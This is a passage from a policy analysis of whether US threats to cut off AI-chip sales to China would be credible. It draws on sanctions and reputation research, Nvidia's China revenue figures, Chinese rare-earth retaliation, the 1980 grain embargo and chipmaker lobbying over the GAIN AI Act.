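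Morgan and Kobayashi think that bargaining models fail because they misunderstand what sanctions cost. Governments don't carry out most sanctions themselves. They pass laws, and firms then obey, evade or adapt to them. If sanctions stop $3 million of trade a year, the loss is not $3 million every year until they end. It is the cost of finding new suppliers and customers, which firms pay once. After that, the target has little to gain by giving in, and the firms may not want the old trade back. Morgan and Kobayashi cite earlier work showing that targets which yield to sanctions usually do so within months. (Most bargaining models leave firms out altogether, though one by Bapat and Kwon includes them.)

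This account is a conjecture offered after the bargaining model's predictions failed, but it fits chips in some ways. A Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's processors has already absorbed much of the harm of losing Nvidia's. Computing power differs from most goods, however, because a developer that settles for slower chips continues to face longer training runs and larger electricity bills. How quickly L shrinks after a cutoff therefore depends on how good the substitutes are.

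### Whether sanctions reveal resolve

If threats worked by revealing resolve, they should succeed more often when the target had reason to believe the sender. Walentek and colleagues tested whether this happens when the two countries have close diplomatic ties, which may help them read each other's intentions, and when the sender is a democracy, whose leaders may face higher audience costs for an empty threat. They measured diplomatic closeness by alliance distance, the number of links between two countries in the worldwide network of alliances. In the 280 cases that ended without sanctions, neither alliance distance nor the sender's level of democracy had a significant effect.

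Walentek and colleagues found that threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions between direct allies, but that imposed sanctions became more successful than threats as alliance ties grew more distant. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was more democratic. They interpret this as a sign that information and audience costs affect the outcome, but a difference between two success rates can come from a change in either one. Alliance distance and democracy scores are also indirect measures. Two allies may settle quickly because they like each other, and a democracy score doesn't measure whether voters care about a particular threat, which survey experiments can test directly.

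Imposing sanctions may not reveal much about the sender's resolve either. Researchers fitted a signalling game to 183 cases in which the sender belonged to the UN Security Council or the G8, to measure how much sanctions changed the target's view of that resolve. They estimated that targets put the chance of the sender escalating at about 41% on average before the sanctions and at almost the same figure afterwards, whereas military challenges changed targets' views much more. The researchers concluded that sanctions usually burden the sender so little that a bluffing government could impose them too.

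Their game had no threat stage, so it tested whether sanctions signal something worse to come, not whether a target believes a threat of sanctions. It still gives some reason to think that Beijing would learn very little from a brief hold on chip licences.

Estimates of this kind also depend heavily on the statistical method. A signalling game can have several equilibria, so the same costs and beliefs are consistent with different behaviour. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, generated artificial data from a game whose parameters they knew and found that the usual techniques often failed to recover them, however much data they had. With improved methods and real sanctions data, they found that leaders with very low or very high audience costs were more likely to threaten sanctions than leaders in between. If that is right, observers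 cannot tell from a threat alone whether the leader could drop it freely or would face very high audience costs for doing so.

### Whether backing down damages the next threat

Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) examined whether a target considers how the sender treated the last country that defied it. Using US threats from 1971 to 2000, it found strong evidence that targets were less likely to yield if the United States had recently backed down against another country, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to yield if it had recently imposed sanctions. These results suggest that carrying out one threat would not fully restore the credibility lost by dropping another.

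Walentek and colleagues found a similar pattern while testing other things. The odds that a threat would succeed doubled with each step up a three-point scale of the sender's past commitment to its sanctions. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg 2008) also concludes that senders should look after their record. It opens with a case in which China was the target. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, American politicians threatened year after year to withdraw China's normal trade terms unless it improved human rights. A business council estimated that withdrawing them could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. The United States never withdrew them, and in May 1994 President Clinton stopped linking China's trade terms to human rights.

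Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that governments judge each other by their past behaviour. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A government that backs down has done what its rival wanted, so the rival attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not count on it happening again. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so. In one of his cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines for Western troops to leave Berlin and then let the deadlines pass. American and British officials continued to take his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing.

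Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that scholars who doubted that reputation matters had mainly studied crises already under way. A state with a reputation for resolve may avoid many crises, so studying only the crises that happen introduces its own selection effect. In their analysis of military disputes, countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges.

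The two sides draw on different evidence. Mercer and Press studied what leaders said to each other in a few military crises, where the stakes were high and intelligence services were working hard. Peterson had many more cases, mostly less dramatic, but could see only whether targets yielded, not what they were thinking. His result could therefore have another explanation. A government that backed down last year may have done so because its exporters objected, and even a target that doesn't believe in reputations can see that they will probably object again this year.

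The empty American threats over China's trade status in the 1990s fit either account. Beijing could have learned from each threat that the next would be empty too, or it could have looked at how much American companies wanted its market. The two accounts lead to different predictions when the sender's interests change. Suppose Washington backs down over one chip and then becomes much more afraid of Chinese AI. If Press is right, Beijing should believe the next threat, since Washington now has more at stake. On Peterson's evidence, Beijing would still be sceptical. The sensible reading for chips lies between these. The target learns something about the sender's costs from a reversal, but that information goes out of date as the costs change.

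### How far the findings apply to chips

The finding about target cost should apply best to AI chips. Peksen and Peterson's work suggests that sanctions are more attractive to a sender when the target has nowhere else to buy, and few firms outside American control can supply advanced chips in quantity. The target's potential loss is therefore larger than in an ordinary trade dispute, where a country can usually sell its steel or buy its wheat elsewhere.

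The success rates are a poor guide to chip threats against China. China accounts for only about 45 of the cases in TIES, all from before 2006, when its economy was much smaller and it had less to retaliate with. Most targets in the dataset could not have seriously harmed the United States in return. An average over such cases would probably overstate the chance that China gives in to a chip threat, and it cannot show how the United States behaves when the cost of following through is high.

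The statistics are least useful where denial value (D), the sender's gain from the target going without the goods, is large. TIES does not measure D. Its coders also looked for promised rewards only in cases where sanctions were imposed, and warned other researchers against using the results more widely. Researchers therefore cannot use the dataset to check whether a promise of continued supply helped a threat succeed, or whether targets refused because they expected to lose the goods anyway.

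## What a chip cutoff costs the country that imposes it

For the United States, the sender cost (C in the model) has two large parts, the sales its chipmakers lose and the harm from whatever China withholds in return. Company accounts give a fair measure of the lost sales. No comparable accounts are published for the harm from Chinese retaliation, so the best guide to its size is what Washington has conceded to end it.

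### Sales to China in the chipmakers' accounts

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, shows that customers with headquarters in China brought in $12.3 billion (20% of total revenue) in the year to January 2024 and $25.0 billion (19%) in the year to January 2025. The amount fell to $19.7 billion (9%) in the year to January 2026, and most of that year came after the H20 restriction.

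Some published figures are lower. *Nvidia resumes China AI chip sales amid U.S. policy reversal* (Buntz, 2025) puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 13%, or about $17 billion, for the last full year before the restriction. The figures differ because Nvidia used to assign revenue to the country it billed, but since late 2025 has assigned it to the country where the customer is headquartered. The older method left sales to a Chinese company out of China's total if the company paid through a subsidiary in Singapore.

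Neither method isolates the AI chips that enter China. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026), but its shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China came to less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion probably includes gaming cards, and may include chips that Chinese companies installed abroad or built into servers for foreign buyers. C therefore depends on which chips and buyers Washington threatens to cut off. Stopping only licensed chips at the border would not affect most of this revenue, while cutting off every Chinese-owned buyer in the world would put far more of it at risk.

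The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the clearest example of a sudden loss. On 14 April the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia then warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips and materials that it no longer expected to sell. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reported in May. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said it was lower because the company had been able to reuse some of the materials.

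Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter when the restriction took effect, and then could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. Without the restriction, the H20 would have brought in about 15% of Nvidia's revenue in each quarter.

AMD's loss was much smaller. The company told investors in 2025 that the restriction on the MI308, its weakened chip for China, would lead to charges of about $800 million and cut that year's revenue by about $1.5 billion, or roughly 4%.

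Nvidia's sales to China were slow to return. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, although Washington had begun to grant licences again. A year later, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2.1% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

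| Quarter ending | H20 or other licensed Hopper sales | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the restriction | 10% |
| July 2025 | None to China | 0% |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |

Even the $2.4 billion was more than Nvidia had forecast, since its forecast for that quarter assumed no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China. Nvidia has since stopped the licensed Hopper shipments and left those sales out of its next forecast too. If Washington ordered a cutoff now, it would not reduce the revenue Nvidia has told investors to expect.

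### Selling the same capacity to someone else

The figures so far are gross losses. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to the $10.5 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose over the two quarters, for a total loss of $15 billion, would count many of the chips twice. The charge covers money that Nvidia had spent, or had promised to spend, on chips without a buyer. The lost sales would have repaid that money and added a profit. Losing a buyer costs Nvidia the whole sale price of a chip it has already paid for, but only the profit on a chip it has not yet made.

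Nvidia may not even lose profit from a cutoff if its suppliers limit its output and it has more orders than it can fill. It can use the factory time and memory meant for a Chinese order to make chips for an American cloud company. Nvidia was close to this position in November 2025, when TrendForce reported that cloud capacity had sold out and that the Nvidia chips already installed were fully used. Nvidia still described supply constraints in its filing for July 2026. In the three months before, it had raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion.

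If Nvidia lost a $10 billion Chinese order at a gross margin of 75%, its average in that quarter, it would lose $7.5 billion in gross profit. If waiting customers took four fifths of the capacity at the same margin, the loss would be $1.5 billion. The $2.4 billion of October 2026 would have earned $1.8 billion in gross profit at the average margin, before any resale. Nvidia kept less than that because it had to absorb a 25% tariff on the H200s, though the US Treasury gained what Nvidia lost to the tariff.

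Finished chips are harder to redirect than factory time. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and few buyers elsewhere wanted it. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but this let the company reverse only $180 million of the earlier charge. In the first half of 2026, even with supply tight, it took a charge of about $400 million on H200s and materials for which demand had fallen.

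The time between a threat and its deadline therefore affects both C and L. With six months' notice, Nvidia could change its orders at TSMC and have few unsold chips when the cutoff began, which would lower C and make the threat easier to believe. But Chinese companies could use the same six months to stockpile chips, which would lower L, their country's loss from the cutoff.

Resale also depends on the shortage lasting. A cloud company that receives its chips in March instead of September will not order the same chips again in September. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose sales without the Chinese orders. A cutoff that seems to cost nothing during a shortage may become expensive two years later, when Washington still has to maintain it.

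During a chip shortage, the United States as a whole can gain from a cutoff. Customers with American headquarters provided 62% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and they would get many of the chips that China did not. If Nvidia sold every diverted chip at the same price and American AI companies could expand sooner, C would be negative before any retaliation. Washington's threat to withhold chips would then be very believable, but its promise to supply them would not, because it would have both commercial and strategic reasons to stop deliveries.

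### Research, software and suppliers

Nvidia can now fund its research without selling AI chips to China, so the argument that these sales pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead, which chipmakers often make, is now weak. It was stronger in early 2025, when Nvidia's H20 sales of $4.6 billion in one quarter exceeded its research budget of $4.0 billion. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research, 64% more than a year earlier, while selling China almost no AI chips. It spent another $19.7 billion on share buybacks. With that much spare cash, Nvidia does not need to cut research when it loses 2% of its revenue, although a smaller chip designer might.

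The possible loss of software users is more serious. Most AI developers write for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's own programming platform. Their code, tools and habits make it expensive to switch to another chip. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said the question was "whether one of the world's largest markets will run on American platforms", as Inquirer's *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls* reported. If Chinese developers rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips, Nvidia may not win them back when the controls end. Their work would also improve Huawei's software for buyers in other countries. In its July 2026 filing, Nvidia also warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source models mainly on competitors' platforms.

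PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy* reports that Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and said export controls had in effect closed it to American companies. His estimate is twice the most Nvidia has ever earned from Chinese customers in a year, and he had an obvious interest in giving a large number. It also includes stronger chips that Washington already refuses to license, so it is a better measure of the cost of all the controls since 2022 than of the cost of one further cutoff.

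Washington may suffer part of the software loss just by threatening a cutoff. A Chinese developer that fears a cutoff next year has reason to start moving to Huawei this year, whether or not the cutoff comes. Washington cannot recover that loss by backing down, so the loss gives it no reason to back down. Of the losses from switching, C should include only those that an actual cutoff would add.

Foreign suppliers such as TSMC and the South Korean memory makers lose business too. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends about a quarter of its revenue on production and related costs, which would be about $600 million of the October 2026 sales to China. Not all of this goes abroad, and the suppliers can often resell their capacity, as Nvidia does. Losses in Taiwan or South Korea are not part of C, but they could make allied governments less willing to help enforce a cutoff, which would lower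 p, the chance that the cutoff eventually wins the concession.

### How the volume of trade changes a threat

When Nvidia sells more chips to China, a cutoff costs both the United States and China more, so C and L tend to rise and fall together. D does too, since Washington can't deny China many chips if China was going to buy only a few. As trade shrinks, a threat can become easier to believe but less painful for China.

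The following example uses the model to find where the balance lies. As before, Washington values inspections at V = 10, p is 0.2, the audience cost A is 1, and Beijing loses K = 5 if it concedes. At full trade, D is 3, L is 12, and Beijing thinks any sender cost C from 4 to 10 is equally likely. As trade falls, C, D and L all shrink in proportion.

| | Full trade | Half trade | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
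| Sender cost (C), as Beijing sees it | 4 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Highest cost Washington would accept | 6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| China's loss from a cutoff (L) | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Beijing's belief in the threat (q) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Belief at which Beijing concedes | 0.38 | 0.71 | None |
| Beijing's choice | Refuse | Concede | Refuse |

At full trade, a cutoff would hurt China badly, but Beijing sees only one chance in three that Washington would go through with it, so it refuses. At half trade, the cost to Washington is halved, but the highest cost it would accept falls only from 6 to 4.5, because the value of inspections and the embarrassment of backing down do not depend on how many chips Nvidia sells. Beijing now expects Washington to carry out the cutoff, and China's loss would still be large enough to make Beijing concede.

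When trade is at one tenth of its full level, Beijing is certain that Washington would act, but being cut off would cost it less than conceding. Being cut off costs it 1.2, plus a one-in-five chance of conceding later at a cost of 5, for an expected cost of 2.2. Conceding at once costs 5. With these numbers, the threat works only when trade is between a third and three quarters of its full level.

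In this example, the promise to supply chips stays credible at every level of trade. C and D shrink at the same rate, so Washington would always lose more than it gained by cutting off the chips after China complied.

The dollar value of the real trade has moved a long way across this table. The H20 would have brought in between $7 billion and $8 billion a quarter in early 2025. Sales in the quarter to July 2026 were at most about a tenth of that, and sales in the quarter to October 2026 were about a third. These changes show that Nvidia's falling exposure to China isn't enough to conclude that Washington's leverage had grown. They don't show that a threat would have failed in July and worked in October, because prices and chips have changed since early 2025 and the boundaries in the example come from invented numbers.

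China's loss, L, is unlikely to shrink exactly in proportion to trade. It depends on the chips China expects to receive, which may be many more than it bought last quarter. If Washington had promised a million H200s for next year and Chinese companies had built data centres to hold them, cancelling the delivery could hurt even if sales so far had been tiny. The first chips a country loses may also matter least, because companies give up their marginal projects first. Losing the last tenth of supply could then cause more than a tenth of the total loss.

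### Whether selling more would give Washington leverage

Some American officials have argued for selling China more chips because the sales make it dependent. When the government allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, as Buntz reported. Lutnick also told CNBC that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, a country that depends on American chips has more to fear from losing them.

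This is sound for software. If years of using CUDA raised China's loss at full trade from 12 to 18, and nothing else changed, Beijing would concede at a belief of 0.26 instead of 0.38. Its actual belief of 0.33 would then be enough, and the threat that failed in the first column of the table would succeed. Higher sales volume alone would not have this effect, because it would raise C along with L. The case for dependence therefore rests more on making each chip harder to replace than on selling more chips.

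The timing of the losses is less favourable to Washington. The sender loses sales at once, but most of the target's loss comes later because the chips it already has keep working. Suppose China buys 100,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, so that it has 500,000 in use. A year into a cutoff it still has 400,000, while Nvidia has lost a full year of Chinese sales. An AI developer racing foreign rivals would feel the loss sooner, because it needs more chips every year just to keep up. Washington also can no longer withhold the 500,000 chips already sold.

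A deeper problem is that the target can refuse to become dependent. Beijing can work out what an American official means by "addicted" and choose to stay less dependent, even when American chips are better and Chinese companies want them. It appears to have done so. Nvidia wrote in its July 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales and that the company had been unable to sell all the chips for which it held American licences. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

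Lutnick's side could answer that Beijing will not be able to keep refusing the chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before, and their need for computing power is growing. Refusing the chips hurts China, and pressure from its technology industry might lead the government to relax its limits, in which case China's dependence would grow after all. But a government that accepts slower AI development now to avoid American pressure later has shown that it takes that pressure seriously. Drezner's work on rivals would lead us to expect such a choice.

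A separate argument for selling, made by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is that every chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei does not, so American sales deprive Huawei of money and experience. That could be right even if the sales never give Washington leverage. But a government that follows this argument should supply chips steadily and avoid threatening cutoffs, because each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

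### Retaliation with minerals

Chinese retaliation can cost the United States far more than lost chip sales, and most of that cost falls on companies other than the chip sellers. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of car motors, missiles and hard disks. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and some kinds of chip. China earns little from these metals compared with what a buyer can lose without them, because a factory may have to stop when it lacks a magnet worth a few dollars. In the model's terms, when Beijing is the sender, its C is low and the other side's L is high.

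The exchanges of spring 2025 began on 2 April, when Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. Two days later, China started to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shipments slowed, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets. That month the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and Washington understood that China had promised to let the minerals through. When licences were still slow to arrive, Washington accused China of breaking the agreement.

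Then, in late May, the Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell it to China. In June, at talks in London, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences and Washington agreed to remove several of its new restrictions. The department lifted the software restriction on 2 July.

The software restriction is the best example of Washington using its hold over chip technology to obtain something. Washington imposed a cutoff, won a promise within a few weeks and restored the supply, which is how coercion should work. But it used its leverage only to get roughly back to where it had been in March. China gave up part of a restriction it had introduced only in April, and it kept the licensing system, so it could slow the exports again.

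AI chips became part of the same bargaining. Buntz wrote in mid-July, when Nvidia announced the return of the H20, that China had eased its rare-earth rules in exchange for access to chips. If so, China had used its rare-earth controls to win a concession on a product that Washington had restricted on national security grounds. The order of events fits this explanation, but also others, including Nvidia's lobbying.

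A larger confrontation began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least half the shares. The rule immediately brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under American controls. On 9 October China announced far wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products even if Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1% of their value, and Beijing would decide case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced chips. Trump responded the next day by threatening an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on critical software.

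Trump and Xi settled the dispute at a meeting in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans and to act against the export of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, dropped the threatened 100% tariff and halved an existing 20% tariff it had linked to fentanyl. The published terms did not loosen the limits on AI chips.

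Both governments could present the deal as a success, and an outsider can't tell how much either side valued any single item in it. Washington might have valued the affiliates rule highly, or officials might have welcomed a reason to suspend a rule that had caused more trouble than they expected. Still, Washington had long refused to negotiate over export controls, and it suspended this one about six weeks after issuing it, in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the threat of a mineral shortage had changed American policy.

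In November 2025 China also suspended the minerals ban it had imposed in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the suspended clause prohibits, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials that have both civilian and military uses, and requires stricter checks on graphite. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November, five days after the American rule on rented computing power took effect, China's Commerce Ministry extended it to 27 January 2027.

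Neither government announced a threat or a concession in connection with the extension. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, the ministry researcher, who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Times is a state newspaper, so this description is to be expected. The extension is less generous than that suggests, because it lasts two months and the first suspension lasted a year. It ends 17 days after the trade truce is due to expire, which gives Beijing time to see what Washington does about the truce before it decides. China also kept in force a separate ban on supplying these and other dual-use goods to the American military.

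The extension is evidence that retaliation for chip controls is not automatic. Beijing answered the controls of December 2024 within a day, but after the rule of November 2026 it renewed a concession. It may have judged the new rule less harmful, or it may be saving its retaliation for a better moment. Washington can't know which, so C should include the damage retaliation would do multiplied by its probability. If there is a one in four chance of a mineral cutoff that would do 12 units of damage to the United States in the model, retaliation adds 3 to C.

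Adding the cost of retaliation changes the earlier example. At half trade, where the threat worked, an extra cost of 1 raises the range of C from 2–5 to 3–6. Beijing's belief that Washington would follow through falls from 0.83 to 0.5, below the 0.71 at which Beijing would concede. At one tenth of full trade, an extra cost of 3 puts C between 3.4 and 4, above the maximum of 3.3 that Washington would accept. Beijing would then see the threat as a bluff, even though Nvidia had little left to lose in China. Falling chip sales make a threat more believable only if retaliation falls with them, as it might if Beijing matched its response to the harm it suffered.

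The United States can lower this part of C, but slowly. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the country, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries would reduce China's leverage, as Huawei's factories reduce that of the United States, but both take years to build. Until the mines and refineries open, retaliation would probably add more to the cost of a chip cutoff than Nvidia's lost sales, and carmakers and weapons manufacturers would bear much of the cost of retaliation.

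## How chipmakers' losses become political pressure

A dollar lost by Nvidia adds as much to the sender cost (C) as a dollar lost by American households, but it puts more pressure on Washington, because politicians hear most from people who have a lot to lose and the means to organise. To judge whether Washington would carry out a cutoff, Beijing therefore has to consider who in America would lose money as well as how much.

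### Why a concentrated loss counts for more

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a loss concentrated on one company can provoke more resistance than a larger loss spread across many people in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose one policy costs Nvidia $2 billion a year, and another costs 130 million households $4 billion a year in total, or about $31 each. Nvidia would gladly spend $5 million on lobbyists for a 1% chance of stopping the first policy, since that chance is worth $20 million. Hardly any household would spend an afternoon fighting the second to save $31, especially since it would benefit from other people's campaigning anyway.

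William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg applied this reasoning to sanctions in 1988. They treated a government's sanctions as the result of competition among domestic interest groups. The most influential groups get the sanctions they prefer, which may not be the ones that hurt the target most. Some firms profit from sanctions, as a steelmaker does when its government bars a foreign rival's steel, and will support them whether or not the target gives in.

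The model can allow for this by weighting the losses. Suppose a cutoff costs Nvidia 2 and the rest of the country 3. C is then 5, below the 6 that Washington would accept in the original example. But if the president counts Nvidia's loss double, the weighted cost is 7, and Washington backs down.

### Enforcing a cutoff against one's own firms

A government that imposes a cutoff also has to police its own companies. In the game-theoretic model in Bapat and Kwon's *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014), strict enforcement hurts the target, but the sender's firms also lose their share of the target's market, which foreign competitors can take. Governments that fear this loss have a reason to enforce their own sanctions loosely.

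Loose enforcement makes a cutoff easier to announce but less useful as a threat. If half the banned chips still reached China, its loss (L) might fall from 12 to 6. Beijing would then concede only if it thought the chance of a cutoff was at least 0.71, up from 0.38. Because the sender's losses would also shrink, Washington might be quite willing to impose a cutoff that Beijing could tolerate.

Enforcement failures also seem to matter when several countries impose sanctions together. Drezner (2000) concluded that evasion by private firms and backsliding by governments undermined such sanctions more than disagreements in bargaining did.

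Bapat and Kwon's argument only partly applies to chips, because few foreign firms could take Nvidia's place in China. Huawei would probably benefit most, and it is the company U.S. officials least want to help, so they still have a reason to enforce the rules leniently. But they do still enforce them. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over possible export violations.

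### The grain embargo of 1980

American farmers helped end an earlier cutoff. On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter suspended shipments of about 18 million metric tons of farm goods to the Soviet Union, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact* (1981). U.S. Wheat Associates' *Effects of 1980 Grain Embargo Echo Through the Years* notes that farmers had already harvested the grain, so they were in much the same position as Nvidia with its unsold H20s. The United States also had a grain surplus. J.B. Penn, who headed economic research at the Agriculture Department that year, recalls in Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* that prices "just tanked".

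Carter promised to protect farmers. The Agriculture Department lent them more against their crops, bought grain from them directly, and took over contracts that exporters could no longer fulfil. GAO noted that the federal government had never before tried to offset the effects of an export suspension. How the department handled the purchases also led to federal losses. In the model, compensation does not lower C, because taxpayers lose what farmers recover. But compensation moves the loss from a group that would fight the policy to one that would hardly notice, which should make a cutoff easier to keep up.

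The embargo still lasted less than 16 months. Ronald Reagan called for its end while running for president, and he defeated Carter. Carter extended the embargo for another year on 2 January 1981, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, but Reagan lifted it on 24 April. He said farmers "had been unfairly singled out to bear the burden", according to Time's *Bowing to domestic pressure, Reagan ends the grain embargo*. Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, and Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had argued against lifting the embargo. Reagan was far more hostile to the Soviet Union than Carter had been, so a Soviet official who judged American resolve by his speeches would have wrongly expected him to keep it.

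Farm politics may not be the whole explanation, because the embargo was also achieving little. The Soviet Union replaced about 15 million of the 17 million tons of grain it had on order, partly by buying from countries such as Argentina, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*, though the newspaper argued that the embargo still hurt. American exporters were not the main source of the replacement grain, since GAO found that federal monitors had been reasonably successful in discouraging direct shipments from US ports. American farmers were losing sales to foreign competitors, as Bapat and Kwon would expect, and a president who saw little effect on Moscow had less reason to ask them to accept those losses.

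Chipmakers have different political strengths from farmers. Farmers had votes in many states, while Nvidia has few employees but a great deal of money, a famous chief executive and a share price that affects millions of savers. China could not replace American chips as easily as the Soviet Union replaced American grain.

### How chipmakers press their case

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. Nvidia spent $4.95 million in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*. That was less than a third of Alphabet's $16.62 million, and it was small compared with the revenue Nvidia had at stake, since H20 sales brought in that much in under two and a half hours before the April 2025 restriction.

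The disclosures are more useful for showing where a company applies pressure. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. On trade, it lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council, among others, and listed three chip bills. Four of its five lobbyists had previously worked for Congress or the executive branch. Lee (2026) reports in *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* that the company has since formed a political action committee, a fund for donating to candidates.

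Companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct the lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. The total is uncertain because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of about $3.7 million of it.

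A trade association can take a position its members would find awkward to defend on their own. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed a bill requiring firms to track the location of advanced chips, calling the requirement "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If he is right, the industry exaggerated the difficulty of a measure that would have made export controls easier to enforce.

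Personal contact is harder to measure. According to CBS News' sources, Teter spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Huang has dealt with Trump directly and met him shortly before the H20 reversal in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes White House visits and flattery as a strategy that companies across the technology industry have learned.

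Companies can also offer the president something to announce. The Fulcrum's *Trump Reverses Nvidia Chip Ban, Greenlights H20 AI Sales to China* suggests that Nvidia's pledge of $500 billion for AI infrastructure in the United States may have helped to bring back the H20 in July 2025, though it also points to rare earths and concedes that causes are hard to prove. The timing illustrates the difficulty, because the pledge did not prevent the original restriction. Nvidia announced it on 14 April 2025, the day the government told the company that the H20 restriction would last indefinitely.

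In public, chipmakers argue that their losses hurt the country, as Huang did when he asked whether China would "run on American platforms". That argument can be sincere and even correct, but it also gives officials who want to help Nvidia a better justification than the company's profits.

### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. To get an export licence, a seller would have had to confirm that American customers did not want the chips, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that the sale would not delay domestic deliveries or harm American companies operating abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

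These conditions would have made the act close to a ban while chips were scarce, because a company with more orders than it can fill always has a backlog. They would also have weakened any promise by Washington to supply China steadily in return for limits on AI, because a new order from an American cloud company could have interrupted deliveries.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the act, while Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Amazon also supported it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Microsoft and Amazon were among Nvidia's largest customers, and the act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia argued that the act was unnecessary because the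 company would never deprive American customers of chips. But Nvidia would have had less reason to fight the act's conditions if it had been sure of meeting them.

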